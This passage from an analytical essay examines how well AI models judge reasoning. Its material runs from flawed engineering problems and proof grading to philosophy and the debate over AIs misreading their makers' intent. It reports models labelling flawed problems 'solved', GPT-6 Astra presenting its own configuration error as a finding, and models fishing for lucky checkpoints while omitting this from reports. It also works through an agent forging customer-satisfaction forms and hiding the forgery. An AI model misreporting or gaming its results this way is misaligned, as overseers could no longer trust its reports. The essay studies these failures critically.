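One pair concerns a beam resting on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads should lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version a gauge there shows that it has moved down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the gauge reading, and Sonnet 5 treated the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, calculated the lift without it, and gave the status "solved".

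In 12 of 90 replies to flawed problems, the recent models Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 stated the flaw but did not reject the problem. In 11 of the 12, the model solved a corrected problem but reported the original as "solved". In the other, the model gave numbers that matched no possible state of the beam. An engineer reading these replies could find the flaw, but software that read only the status would miss it. Five of the 11 replies mentioned the flaw only in the prose and not in the structured answer.

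In their notes, these models described what was wrong with a problem, but they still treated it as sound. This doesn't show that they couldn't judge the problem. Eight of the 12 misses came from problems with one suspicious gauge reading, where ignoring the reading is a sensible repair, so the habit may be less common on other types of problem.

Two AI models, GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5, classified the replies behind these findings without knowing which model had written them, and a third, GPT-6-Astra, settled disagreements. No human expert checked the labels, and Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the three models whose misses the labels describe. The claim that the models solved corrected problems has better support, because Yang and Wang also compared the numbers in the replies with the solutions to those problems.

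Weaker models went wrong earlier. On 14 of the 30 flawed problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Haiku 4.5 neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it on 21 of the 30.

Yang and Wang then repeated part of the experiment with four Claude models, and the results were unstable. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, but now it rejected 12, while still solving 28 of the 30 valid twins. They could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or whether its behaviour simply varies that much. Alongside this run they tried another version of the form, which offered the status "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked for the type of defect and a reason:

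| Model | Flawed rejected: "cannot solve" form | Flawed rejected: "flawed" form | Valid solved: "cannot solve" form | Valid solved: "flawed" form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

A different form can't have taught Opus 4.8 any new mechanics, so it must already have been able to detect most of these flaws. In most of its misses in the first round of tests, it had not mentioned the flaw at all, which suggests that the new form prompted it to look for flaws as well as to report them. However, three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new form.

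A set of simpler mechanics problems shows the same difference between having an ability and using it. Sonnet 5 detected all 21 planted errors when asked to check worked solutions. When it was asked to solve problems, 20 of which had a flawed premise, it rejected only 5 of those 20, or 16 if the prompt included a warning to check. The comparison is rough because spotting a wrong step and spotting a false premise are different tasks. Still, an agent in the middle of a project usually has nobody to ask it whether something is flawed.

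### Judging long proofs

Errors in a long proof can be harder to find than a contradictory gauge reading. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 888 proofs that language models had written for undergraduate and doctoral problems. Mathematicians had marked each proof and located its errors. A model got credit for rejecting a bad proof only if its reasons matched the mathematicians'. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, accepted 79 per cent of the valid proofs and correctly rejected 55 per cent of the invalid ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 94 and 35 per cent. These models are older than the GPT-6 models in the mechanics study, so newer ones may do better.

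Kong and colleagues compared how well each model wrote proofs with how well it judged them on 31 doctoral-level problems. The better provers tended to be stricter judges, rejecting more of the invalid proofs but also more of the valid ones. Skill at proving had a rank correlation of 0.784 with rejecting invalid proofs, −0.492 with accepting valid ones, and only 0.214 with a score that combined the two. In the full set, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for instance by treating a conventional omission as a real gap.

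GPT-5.5 also missed kinds of error that it seldom made. Only 2 of its own 94 failed proofs went wrong mainly through structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, but it accepted 25 proofs with such errors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Kong and colleagues had selected proofs on which an automatic judge gave inconsistent verdicts. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found the opposite mismatch, in which models had the judgement they needed but didn't apply it to their own work. When asked for proofs in a simple logical language, which a program can check step by step, the models often wrote inferences that they rejected when shown them in isolation.

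Training can make a weaker prover better than a stronger one at judging proofs. Kong and colleagues trained Intern-S2-Preview, an open model, on experts' assessments of proofs. The model had scored 27.0 on their undergraduate proof-writing test, compared with 64.5 for GPT-5.5. On 94 proofs not used in training, its combined score for accepting valid proofs and rejecting invalid ones rose from 61.5 to 82.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5. Some of the gain came from having the model read each proof eight times and accept it only if it judged the proof valid every time.

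Rejecting a proof if any one of several readings finds a flaw catches more invalid proofs but also rejects more valid ones. If each reading has a 50 per cent chance of catching a certain flaw, eight independent readings have a 99.6 per cent chance of catching it. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a valid proof, eight readings will reject 34 per cent of valid proofs. Readings by one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so both effects are smaller in practice. In this test, the rule raised the share of invalid proofs that the model rejected from 77 to 85 per cent and lowered the share of valid proofs that it accepted from 81 to 79 per cent.

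Human experts don't agree perfectly about proofs either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58 per cent of the time and came within one point 85 per cent of the time. They scored 0.76 on a measure of agreement that allows for chance and penalises large differences most, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

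How hard it is to judge a solution depends on what the judge is given. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) used 1,000 olympiad proofs graded by experts and found that the judge doesn't need to be a strong model if it only has to pass or fail a proof and has a correct solution to compare it with, which nobody has for an open problem.

Irrelevant context can also change a model's verdicts, so its score as a judge depends partly on what else it has been given to read. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested models that kept notes from earlier conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 22 per cent of incorrect mathematical solutions without notes, and 29 per cent when it had notes from a conversation in which someone had asked for kindness after a painful event. Notes from users who had suffered because of lax feedback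 led all five Claude models to give lower marks to fully correct olympiad proofs.

### Leaving the checking to a program

In some of the most impressive recent mathematics, a program can check the model's proofs, so the model does not have to judge them. For the results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company's model solved the problems and then translated each argument into Lean, a language for writing formal proofs that comes with a proof checker.

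OpenAI published a much larger collection on 6 October 2026, containing 722 manuscripts by an internal model that report progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. If a manuscript has no formal proof that a program can check, either the model or a human reader has to find the mistakes. We can't tell from three withdrawals how many errors remain, because one day is very little time to read hundreds of papers.

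A reliable proof checker such as Lean can make up for a model's poor judgement. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of writing a correct proof at each attempt and cannot tell which attempts are correct. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of writing at least one correct proof, which the checker will identify. The model and the checker can then solve the problem together, although the model alone could not have identified the correct proof. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem, since Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written.

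An agent with a practical goal can often do something similar. If the engineer in the paperclip workshop argues that a new alloy will run smoothly, the agent can feed a short length through the machine instead of assessing her argument. Where such tests are easy to run, the agent could become very good at making paperclips and remain a mediocre judge of reasoning.

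## Judging arguments that no test can settle

Many questions have no test as simple as feeding a length of wire through a machine. No experiment can show whether a promise is binding when no one would find out you broke it. In strategy, people see how a decision turns out, but usually only once and only for the option they chose. A scientist who picks a research question may wait years to learn whether it was worth asking, and may never learn what the rejected questions would have led to.

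Even when outcomes can be observed, a few of them provide very little evidence. Suppose one adviser's plans succeed 60 per cent of the time and another's succeed 50 per cent of the time. After one plan from each, there is a 30 per cent chance that the better adviser is ahead, a 20 per cent chance that the worse one is, and a 50 per cent chance that they are level. After 100 plans each, the better adviser is ahead about 91 per cent of the time. A government choosing between two war strategies can't run that many trials of each, as a workshop testing lengths of wire can in an afternoon.

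Developers who train a model to judge such arguments also have no correct answers to reward it for matching, and no reliable way to find out afterwards how good its judgement has become.

### The comparison with badly drawn hands

Wei Dai, a writer who is self-taught in AI and philosophy, worries that AI systems will for this reason be worse at philosophy than at most other things. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares philosophy with a notorious weakness of the image generators of the time. They often drew hands with four or six fingers or with two thumbs, although they were good at much else. Dai goes through the explanations people gave for this and asks which of them also hold for philosophy:

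| | Hands | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples in the training data | Scarce, since most hands are tiny or partly hidden | Scarce, among a lot of unhelpful text labelled "philosophy" |
| Share of the training data | Low | Low |
| Producing more good examples | Easy: take more photographs | Slow and difficult |
| Understanding of the subject | Good: anatomy holds no deep mysteries | Poor |
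| Recognising a bad result | Easy: count the fingers | Difficult |

Hands were difficult for a while because examples were scarce, but Dai did not expect this to last. Developers could collect more photographs, use what they knew about anatomy and see at once whether a fix had worked, none of which they can do for philosophy.

Philosophers don't agree on what a good result would look like. A commenter on Dai's post points out that followers of Jacques Derrida and analytic philosophers may each say the other's work isn't philosophy, so the examples a developer counts as good depend on whom they ask. Dai agrees that this is a hard part of the problem. He hopes that a theory of what philosophers are doing when they do philosophy would help, and guesses that without one, developers will filter the training data by their own taste.

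He also worries that models might only seem to get better at philosophy. When he wrote, he thought almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy, but many more people would if models appeared to improve, and it could be hard to talk them out of it. Models could mislead people this way because an argument can look right to everyone and still be wrong. The same can't easily happen with pictures of hands, which are right if they look right to everyone.

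The comparison makes a convincing case that bad philosophy would be hard to notice and correct. It gives less reason to expect a model's philosophy to be bad, because the model might acquire philosophical skill while learning something else.

### Whether the skill comes with general intelligence

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI could become able to judge philosophical arguments without being selected for it, as humans did. Evolution selected for a broader ability to reason, which people later used to do philosophy. It did not select for correct philosophical beliefs. For example, people did not leave more descendants by solving Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two when a reliable predictor has already filled them according to what it expected you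 to do. Building a superintelligence might likewise require a general intelligence that also works on philosophical questions.

The essay gives examples of things people know but cannot check, such as that stars that have moved beyond the visible universe still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with the appearance of age. Philosophers have also learned that some views their predecessors took seriously are false, such as logical positivism, which held roughly that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or someone could verify it.

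One objection is that people are good at ethics only because moral truths are facts about what people would value after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog answers that whether God exists doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, and that facts about what people would value should be easier for an AI to find out, because they are verifiable. The second answer is hasty, because nobody has ever observed what a person values after ideal reflection. Another objection is that a mind may need to feel pain to understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models learn human intuitions from human text, and that current models already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. This supports the claim that AIs can have philosophical skill, but a skill learned from text need not come from competence at pursuing goals.

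Evolution is also a single example, and the evidence that it produced philosophical ability comes from people using that ability. When philosophers are evenly split between two incompatible answers, at least half of them are wrong, however intelligent they are. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about probability and memory loss, while admitting that philosophers disagree about it. General intelligence has clearly enabled people to discuss such questions well, but it has been much less successful at getting them to agree.

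Bentham's Bulldog is also unsure, and gives odds of perhaps 60 per cent that people could, at least in principle, create AIs able to answer the important moral questions correctly. The essay rates current models' answers as better than most undergraduates' but worse than doctoral students'.

### Consistent but wrong

The essay contains a serious objection to its own argument. Reasoning may only make a thinker's beliefs more coherent, in which case someone who starts from the wrong place could reflect with great care and remain in error. Consider three claims:

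- A promise matters morally even if nobody would ever find out that you broke it.
- Nothing matters morally except people's experiences.
- Some broken promises make no difference to anyone's experiences.

These claims can't all be true, so a thinker has to give up at least one, but logic doesn't determine which. A person who is surest about promises will give up the claim about experiences, while someone surest about experiences will conclude that some promises don't matter. Both then have consistent beliefs, and neither has made a logical mistake.

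When tests are possible, evidence can correct a poor initial estimate. Suppose one agent gives the new alloy a 90 per cent chance of running smoothly and another gives it 10 per cent. They watch five independent trials, each with a result three times as likely if the alloy is good as if it is bad. The first agent ends up 99.95 per cent sure the alloy is good and the second 96 per cent sure, so their starting estimates hardly matter any more. If they disagree in the same way about the promise, they have no trials to watch. They can exchange arguments, but how much an argument changes either agent's mind depends on what else that agent already believes.

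An agent could therefore be excellent at spotting contradictions, ambiguous words and unsupported steps, and still reach bad conclusions. Those skills are a large part of judging reasoning, and they plausibly carry over from engineering to ethics. Knowing how much to trust a premise that nobody can test carries over less easily.

### A ladder of judges

Bentham's Bulldog also describes ways to get good philosophy from AI if it doesn't come by default. One is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers assess a generation of AIs and developers modify the AIs to do better. Those AIs then assess the next generation, and so on. The judges are supposed to grade the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agree with the answer, although a bad enough answer can be evidence that the reasoning went wrong.

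The plan depends on people and machines being able to recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own. People often can. It is easier to see that Derek Parfit did very good philosophy than to do it at his level. But the plan requires this to remain true at every step, including steps far above any human philosopher. Experiments on checkable problems give only partial support for this. When Qi and colleagues trained models on the models' own verdicts about logic puzzles, a larger model improved almost as much as it did with true answers, while the smallest barely improved. The first judge may therefore need to be fairly competent already. Qi and colleagues could see which models had failed because they had the true answers, which nobody has for philosophy.

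Mistakes could also build up from one generation to the next. Suppose each generation of judges has an independent 95 per cent chance of rewarding real improvement and a 5 per cent chance of rewarding something that only resembles it. The chance that ten generations in a row get it right is about 60 per cent. Later judges might notice an earlier mistake, but they might also have inherited the standards that produced it.

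As a safeguard, Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AIs and trusting them where they agree. This helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose three AIs each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent and all three agree, their answer is right about 93 per cent of the time. If all three inherited the same errors from human texts, they will always agree but still be right only 70 per cent of the time. The AIs may also not agree at all, because, as Bentham's Bulldog concedes, an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers.

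AI judges may also favour work that resembles their own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own output, and could be more so. Any such bias may partly reflect an inability to tell good answers from bad ones, since a model that got a question wrong will often accept the same wrong answer from another source. Either way, it would be a problem for the ladder, because a judge that rewards its successors for thinking as it does will pass on its blind spots, and greater capability can't be relied on to remove them.

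### Choosing a way of reasoning by its results

The essay describes another proposal, which it attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, as arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", meaning broad approaches to forming beliefs. One might put more weight on intuitions, another on simple theories, and another on judgements about particular cases. The developers would see which approach does best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the best-performing AIs the questions whose answers nobody can check, and trust what they say.

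This approach explicitly assumes that the methods that work best where people can check the answers also work best where they can't. It avoids one weakness of the ladder, since success on checkable questions doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. But two methods could get the same results on every checkable question and disagree about everything else.

Suppose one AI always prefers the simplest theory that fits the evidence. A second AI does the same where there is evidence, but otherwise relies on strong intuitions about particular cases. The two will make identical forecasts of steel prices. When asked about the secret promise, the first may settle on a single rule, such as that only experiences matter, while the second insists that breaking the promise is wrong. Checking their forecasts against actual steel prices can't show us which of them to believe about the promise.

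Developers could partly test Shulman's assumption by choosing among the approaches using mathematics and physics, then checking whether the chosen approach also does best in a very different field, on questions whose answers the AI has had no chance to learn. These could be history questions answered only in unpublished archives. Success would be evidence for the assumption, because it would show that good methods can carry over between distant subjects. But ethics might still be further from history than history is from physics.

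Bentham's Bulldog mentions two ways the plan could fail. Reasoning well about checkable matters may mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data, and being right about ethics may require the right intuitions to begin with. Bentham's Bulldog replies that many bad human intuitions come from known biases, such as neglecting how large a problem is because we can't picture it, and that a superintelligence presumably wouldn't have the standard ones. That could remove a common source of error, but two unbiased thinkers could still start from different intuitions and disagree about the promise.

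### Whether truths about values fit together

A preference for simple, unified theories works well in physics because facts about the physical world fit together. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) asks in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* what happens to a language model if facts about values don't fit together.

When truths are consistent and connected, a model can use some of them to find others, and so correct errors and fill gaps in its training data. If one text dates a general's death in battle to 1815 and another describes him writing letters in 1820, at least one of them is wrong, and other records may show which. If three towns lie along a straight road, a model can add the distances between neighboring towns to get the distance between the outer two, even if that distance appears in no text.

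Queloz argues that this help is largely missing in questions about what to do, because values are plural, incompatible and incommensurable. For example, a doctor may value both honesty and kindness, but these can conflict when a dying patient asks whether the treatment was a mistake. If the two values are incommensurable, there is no common scale for weighing them against each other. Knowing how wise doctors handled ten such conversations then doesn't determine the right answer in the eleventh. Queloz concludes that the less a model can rely on truths fitting together, the less people can rely on it to do their practical deliberation for them. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), he adds that this limits AI that gives general moral advice as well as AI tailored to a single person.

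If Queloz is right, Shulman's plan has a problem, because on checkable questions it rewards the habit of expecting truths to form a system. However, Queloz's conclusion holds only insofar as truths about values are unsystematic, and philosophers who believe in a single moral principle would deny this. The argument also applies partly to people, who don't have a common scale for honesty and kindness either. Some hard cases may have no correct answer, and what matters then may be that the person who has to live with the choice makes it.

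On the account in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the trouble Queloz finds in questions of value comes from how developers build current systems, which can reproduce and interpolate but struggle to systematically recombine what they have learned. The subject matter would then be less important, and we would expect similar failures in mathematics. OpenAI's recent proofs make such a general limit hard to believe. They fit better with Queloz's view that models do well where truths fit together systematically and a proof checker can confirm the results.

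### How models do at open-ended work

Research sits between mathematics and philosophy, because nobody can prove that one experiment is more worthwhile than another, but experienced people often agree on which is. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published results from giving six leading models 11 tasks like those its own staff do, such as designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

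*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. The models were better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments.

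In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the models under study too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If a model gets 70 per cent of its completed runs right, and the experimenter counts that share of unfinished runs as wrong, its score falls to 0.78 × 70, or about 55 per cent. You can't tell from the scores alone that the experimenter caused the drop. Finding the cause requires asking whether the result has a mundane explanation, and an agent can finish the task without asking.

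A test that included newer models had a similar result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong reports that none of six models produced work that met Epoch's standard for its own employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability.

Epoch's staff set the requirements, so the scores measure agreement with one group of experts. On matters of taste, such as how much to put in a graphic, a model could disagree with them without being wrong. The faulty pilot experiment is stronger evidence because its mistake isn't a matter of taste. There are also few tasks, and a single attempt shows what a model usually does, which may be less than it can do.

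A model can see the problem and still get poor results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. For comparison, Epoch used a method that human researchers had published but neither model had seen. Allowing for the extra time its method took, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains, and Fable 5 achieved none.

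Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's mean. The models' notes show that both correctly recognised that this would inflate their results, but they did not act on that judgement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

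Models do much better at research when a benchmark measures success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour such as deception out of a model. The agents' best methods scored higher on the benchmarks than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the humans' ideas to start from did not help. The agents could try many methods and keep whatever scored well, so they had less need to judge in advance which ideas were good. Chen and colleagues warn that if agents are given research that is harder to supervise, flawed human judgement could let the agents' errors through.

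### Winning agreement

Even where there is no benchmark, an argument's success with an audience doesn't show that it is good. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence of skill at predicting and influencing people, which an agent would need to win over a conscientious engineer, but not evidence that the systems can tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

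Debating shows how a system can be good at pursuing a goal without being able to judge reasoning. Suppose a coin toss decides which side of a yes-or-no question a system has to defend, and it persuades 80 per cent of its listeners whichever side it gets. Half the time it defends the false answer, so half of the people it persuades end up with a false belief. Its success rate would be the same whether or not it could tell which side was right. To learn anything about its judgement, we would have to ask it separately which side is right, then find some way to check its answer.

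Persuasive skill also makes such checking harder, which matters for both Dai's worry and the ladder of judges. If human raters accept 60 per cent of arguments that are sound but plain and 75 per cent of arguments that are unsound but polished, a model trained on their approval gets more of it by learning polish than soundness, and the raters will report that its philosophy is improving. A proof checker would reject unsound arguments in mathematics however polished they were, but philosophy has no such checker. The developers would need raters who are harder to impress, and would have to choose them without a test.

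## Recognising that a plan is not what was intended

People can usually say whether a plan is what they had in mind when they gave an instruction. An AI that carries out a plan its makers never wanted therefore seems to be making a mistake it could easily have caught. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard made this objection in 2006 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

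### Smiles and smileys

In 2001 Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building the result into much more intelligent machines as their basic values. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that this scenario was contradictory, because the AI would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy yet unable to tell a smiley face from a human one.

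In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email from that June, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. A computer can do that by comparing the pictures pixel by pixel. To sort pictures into "happiness" and "not happiness", it also needs a rule about which differences matter, and the pictures don't contain that rule.

Yudkowsky illustrates this in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, with a story that he warns may not be true. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but all their photographs of tanks come from cloudy days and all their photographs of empty forest from sunny ones, so the network learns to recognise the weather. The network looks foolish only in comparison with what the researchers hoped it would learn. In the email, Yudkowsky reverses the story so that the researchers want to detect clouds and the network learns to detect tanks,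 and says they would have thought that stupid too.

Many rules can fit the same training data. For example, there are 16 possible black-and-white pictures with four pixels, and 2^16 = 65,536 rules for sorting them into two groups. If a trainer labels ten of the pictures, 2^6 = 64 rules still agree with every label. Learning methods favour some rules over others, so this count doesn't show that a learner will pick a bad one. But however intelligent the learner is, it can't work out which rule the trainer had in mind without some evidence about the trainer.

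Hibbard replied that people largely agree about what counts as a human being. He wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify things as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". By then he had given up on fixing the machine's recognition of happiness in advance. In his newer design, the machine would keep learning what happiness is and be rewarded when people agreed with it.

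That "if" makes the claim depend on the machine's reward as well as its intelligence. Yudkowsky thought the newer design had the same problem as the old one, because the machine might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" He also argued that accurate recognition wouldn't be enough. An AI with exactly Hibbard's concept of a human smile could still fix people's faces in permanent smiles and make copies of them. This argument works against a goal of producing smiles, but less well against Hibbard's broader aim of long-term human happiness.

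The mistake might also go unnoticed during training. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it never has to choose between smileys and happy people. In an earlier email, Yudkowsky wrote that once the machine is a superintelligence, a vast number of smileys would far outweigh its makers' frowns.

Hibbard was right that such a machine could tell the difference. Whether it would act on the difference depends on what its goal is.

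### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, defends Hibbard's side with an argument about how an intelligent system treats its own mistakes. In the scenario of the title, an AI with the goal of maximising human happiness decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, although they object. Richard Loosemore, then at Wells College in New York, argues as follows:

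1. An AI able to overpower humanity would know that its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts may not match anything definite in the world, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut off its searches somewhere, so a conclusion may depend on where it stopped.
2. The programmers tell it that the drip is not what they intended, and that a design error must have led it to this plan. Their protest is evidence that its reasoning has failed.
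3. If the AI goes ahead regardless, it is treating its conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
4. The AI would then know that it makes mistakes while acting as though it couldn't. Loosemore thinks no coherent intelligence could tolerate this contradiction.
5. The dangerous AI is therefore extremely implausible. One that noticed the contradiction would probably redesign itself to remove it. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Loosemore adds that an AI this "dumb" throughout its development would never learn enough to outsmart humanity.

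Loosemore's last step makes this an argument about competence. He expects that if an AI reasons badly about what its makers intended, it will also reason badly about other things, and so fail long before it becomes dangerous.

He thinks people find the scenario plausible because they assume a design he calls a Canonical Logical AI. In this design, symbols stand for definite things, and logical rules combine them into statements with some degree of truth. A separate part of the system holds explicit goal statements, divides them into subgoals and maximises expected utility. One badly written goal statement can then misdirect everything the system does.

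Loosemore prefers a design he calls Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, in which many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The elements may have no clear meaning individually. The system's goals work in the same way. It would be influenced by everything it had learned about happiness, including how people react when someone forces happiness on them, instead of following a single sentence about it. Loosemore notes that about seven billion humans already had minds of this general kind, whereas nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind.

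Human minds are not entirely reassuring evidence, though. An employee can understand exactly what the boss meant and still do something else.

### Doubting beliefs without doubting the goal

The first reply in the LessWrong discussion is that Loosemore's opponents don't believe in the doctrine. On their view, the AI would understand the protest and accept that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It would carry on because its goal is to make people happy, in whatever sense its design gives to "happy", rather than to do what its programmers want. Supporters of this reply sum it up as "the genie knows, but doesn't care".

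Another participant suggests that the doctrine is really about the infallibility of goals. Suppose the nanny's goal is to make people's brain chemistry resemble a recorded sample. It could be modest about its beliefs and accept advice on how to match the sample. But if someone told it that matching the sample wasn't true happiness, it could agree and still have no reason to stop. The designers made a mistake when they chose the goal, but the plan still succeeds by the AI's own standard. Yudkowsky had made the related point to Hibbard in 2006 that the AI *is* the code, so it can't look the code over and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing.

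Loosemore answers that this is what he meant by the doctrine. The AI has overwhelming evidence that its plan conflicts with the goal statement meant to justify it, and it enforces the literal reading anyway. A participant then points out that he has described two different things, an AI that does something foolish because it thinks it is right and an AI that realises the plan is foolish and does it anyway. Loosemore sees no substantial difference, but says he meant something close to the second.

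The difference matters because only the first AI needs a false belief about how reliable its reasoning is. The second can consistently believe both "this is not what they meant" and "this will best achieve my goal". It could also use what it knows about people's intentions to predict what they will do, so ignoring those intentions when it chooses its goal needn't make it incompetent at anything else. The fifth step of the argument works against an AI that ignores evidence in general, but not against one that understands the evidence and has a goal that the evidence doesn't affect.

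The reply also assumes that the AI's design keeps its goals fixed, and a participant objects that this depends on the architecture. If a program crashes because of its code, we don't conclude that it had the goal of crashing. So Yudkowsky's remark that the AI is its code doesn't show that the code contains a fixed goal, and a system of the kind Loosemore prefers might not have one.

### The literal instruction and its meaning

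Suppose the owner of the paperclip workshop tells an agent to keep customers satisfied, and customers rate their satisfaction from 0 to 100 on forms. Good service would produce a score of 70, but the agent could instead forge the forms and report 100.

If the agent's goal is the score itself, forging is worth 100 and good service is worth 70. The owner then discovers the plan and says, "That isn't what I meant." The agent now knows more about the owner, but neither number has changed. If she could stop the forgery, her protest gives the agent a reason to be more secretive.

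Now suppose the agent's goal is whatever the owner meant. It starts out 80 per cent sure that she meant the score, in which case the two plans are again worth 100 and 70. If she meant real satisfaction, forging is worth nothing and good service is still worth 70. Before the protest, the expected values are

forge the forms: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80

serve the customers well: 70

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that she would protest if she had meant the score, and a 90 per cent chance if she had meant real satisfaction. Once she does protest, the probability that she meant the score is

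(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.22, or about 18 per cent

| The agent's goal | Forging, before the protest | Forging, after the protest | Good service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score on the forms | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| What the owner meant | 80 | 18 | 70 |

The second agent drops the forgery because it has learned from the protest that its plan is a poor way to achieve its own goal. It also has a reason to ask before it acts. If it describes the plan and forges only if she doesn't object, its expected value rises from 80 to about 91. This is an instance of Good's theorem, because her answer can change what the agent does. The first agent would gain nothing from asking and might lose its chance to forge the forms.

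Loosemore's argument is convincing for the second agent. If that agent ignored the protest, it would be reasoning badly by its own standard, and an agent that regularly made such mistakes would probably achieve little. Pinker's point that intelligence includes working out what a speaker meant also applies, because the second agent serves its owner better as it gets better at understanding her. Understanding her better wouldn't make the first agent any more willing to do what she wants.

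Giving an AI the second goal is harder than describing it. Designers might instead use a goal that sounds similar, such as the programmers' satisfaction with the AI's code. Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, warned that an AI might best achieve that goal by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that is supposed to check with people before acting would rewire their brains without asking first.

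His question is a good objection if the AI must first get every plan approved by people it has not altered, since rewiring them breaks that condition. But if the AI is maximising satisfaction, rewiring people is just an effective way to produce more of it. An agent that wants to do what the owner meant when she gave the instruction has no such reason to change her mind afterwards, because doing so would not change what she had meant and would destroy the agent's evidence of it.

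Even an agent like this would serve only the person it was built for. A participant in the LessWrong discussion imagines an AI whose goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy. The programmers could convince it that it had misunderstood them, but nobody could convince it to listen to all of humanity instead. If the workshop's owner meant something cruel, an agent that understood her perfectly would carry that out too.

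### Models that recognise their own exploits

Current language models are neural networks, and their developers do not write a single explicit goal statement into them. In that respect they are more like Loosemore's second design than his first. Many of them can describe what a user wants, so we can check whether recognising that a plan is not what the user intended leads them to drop it.

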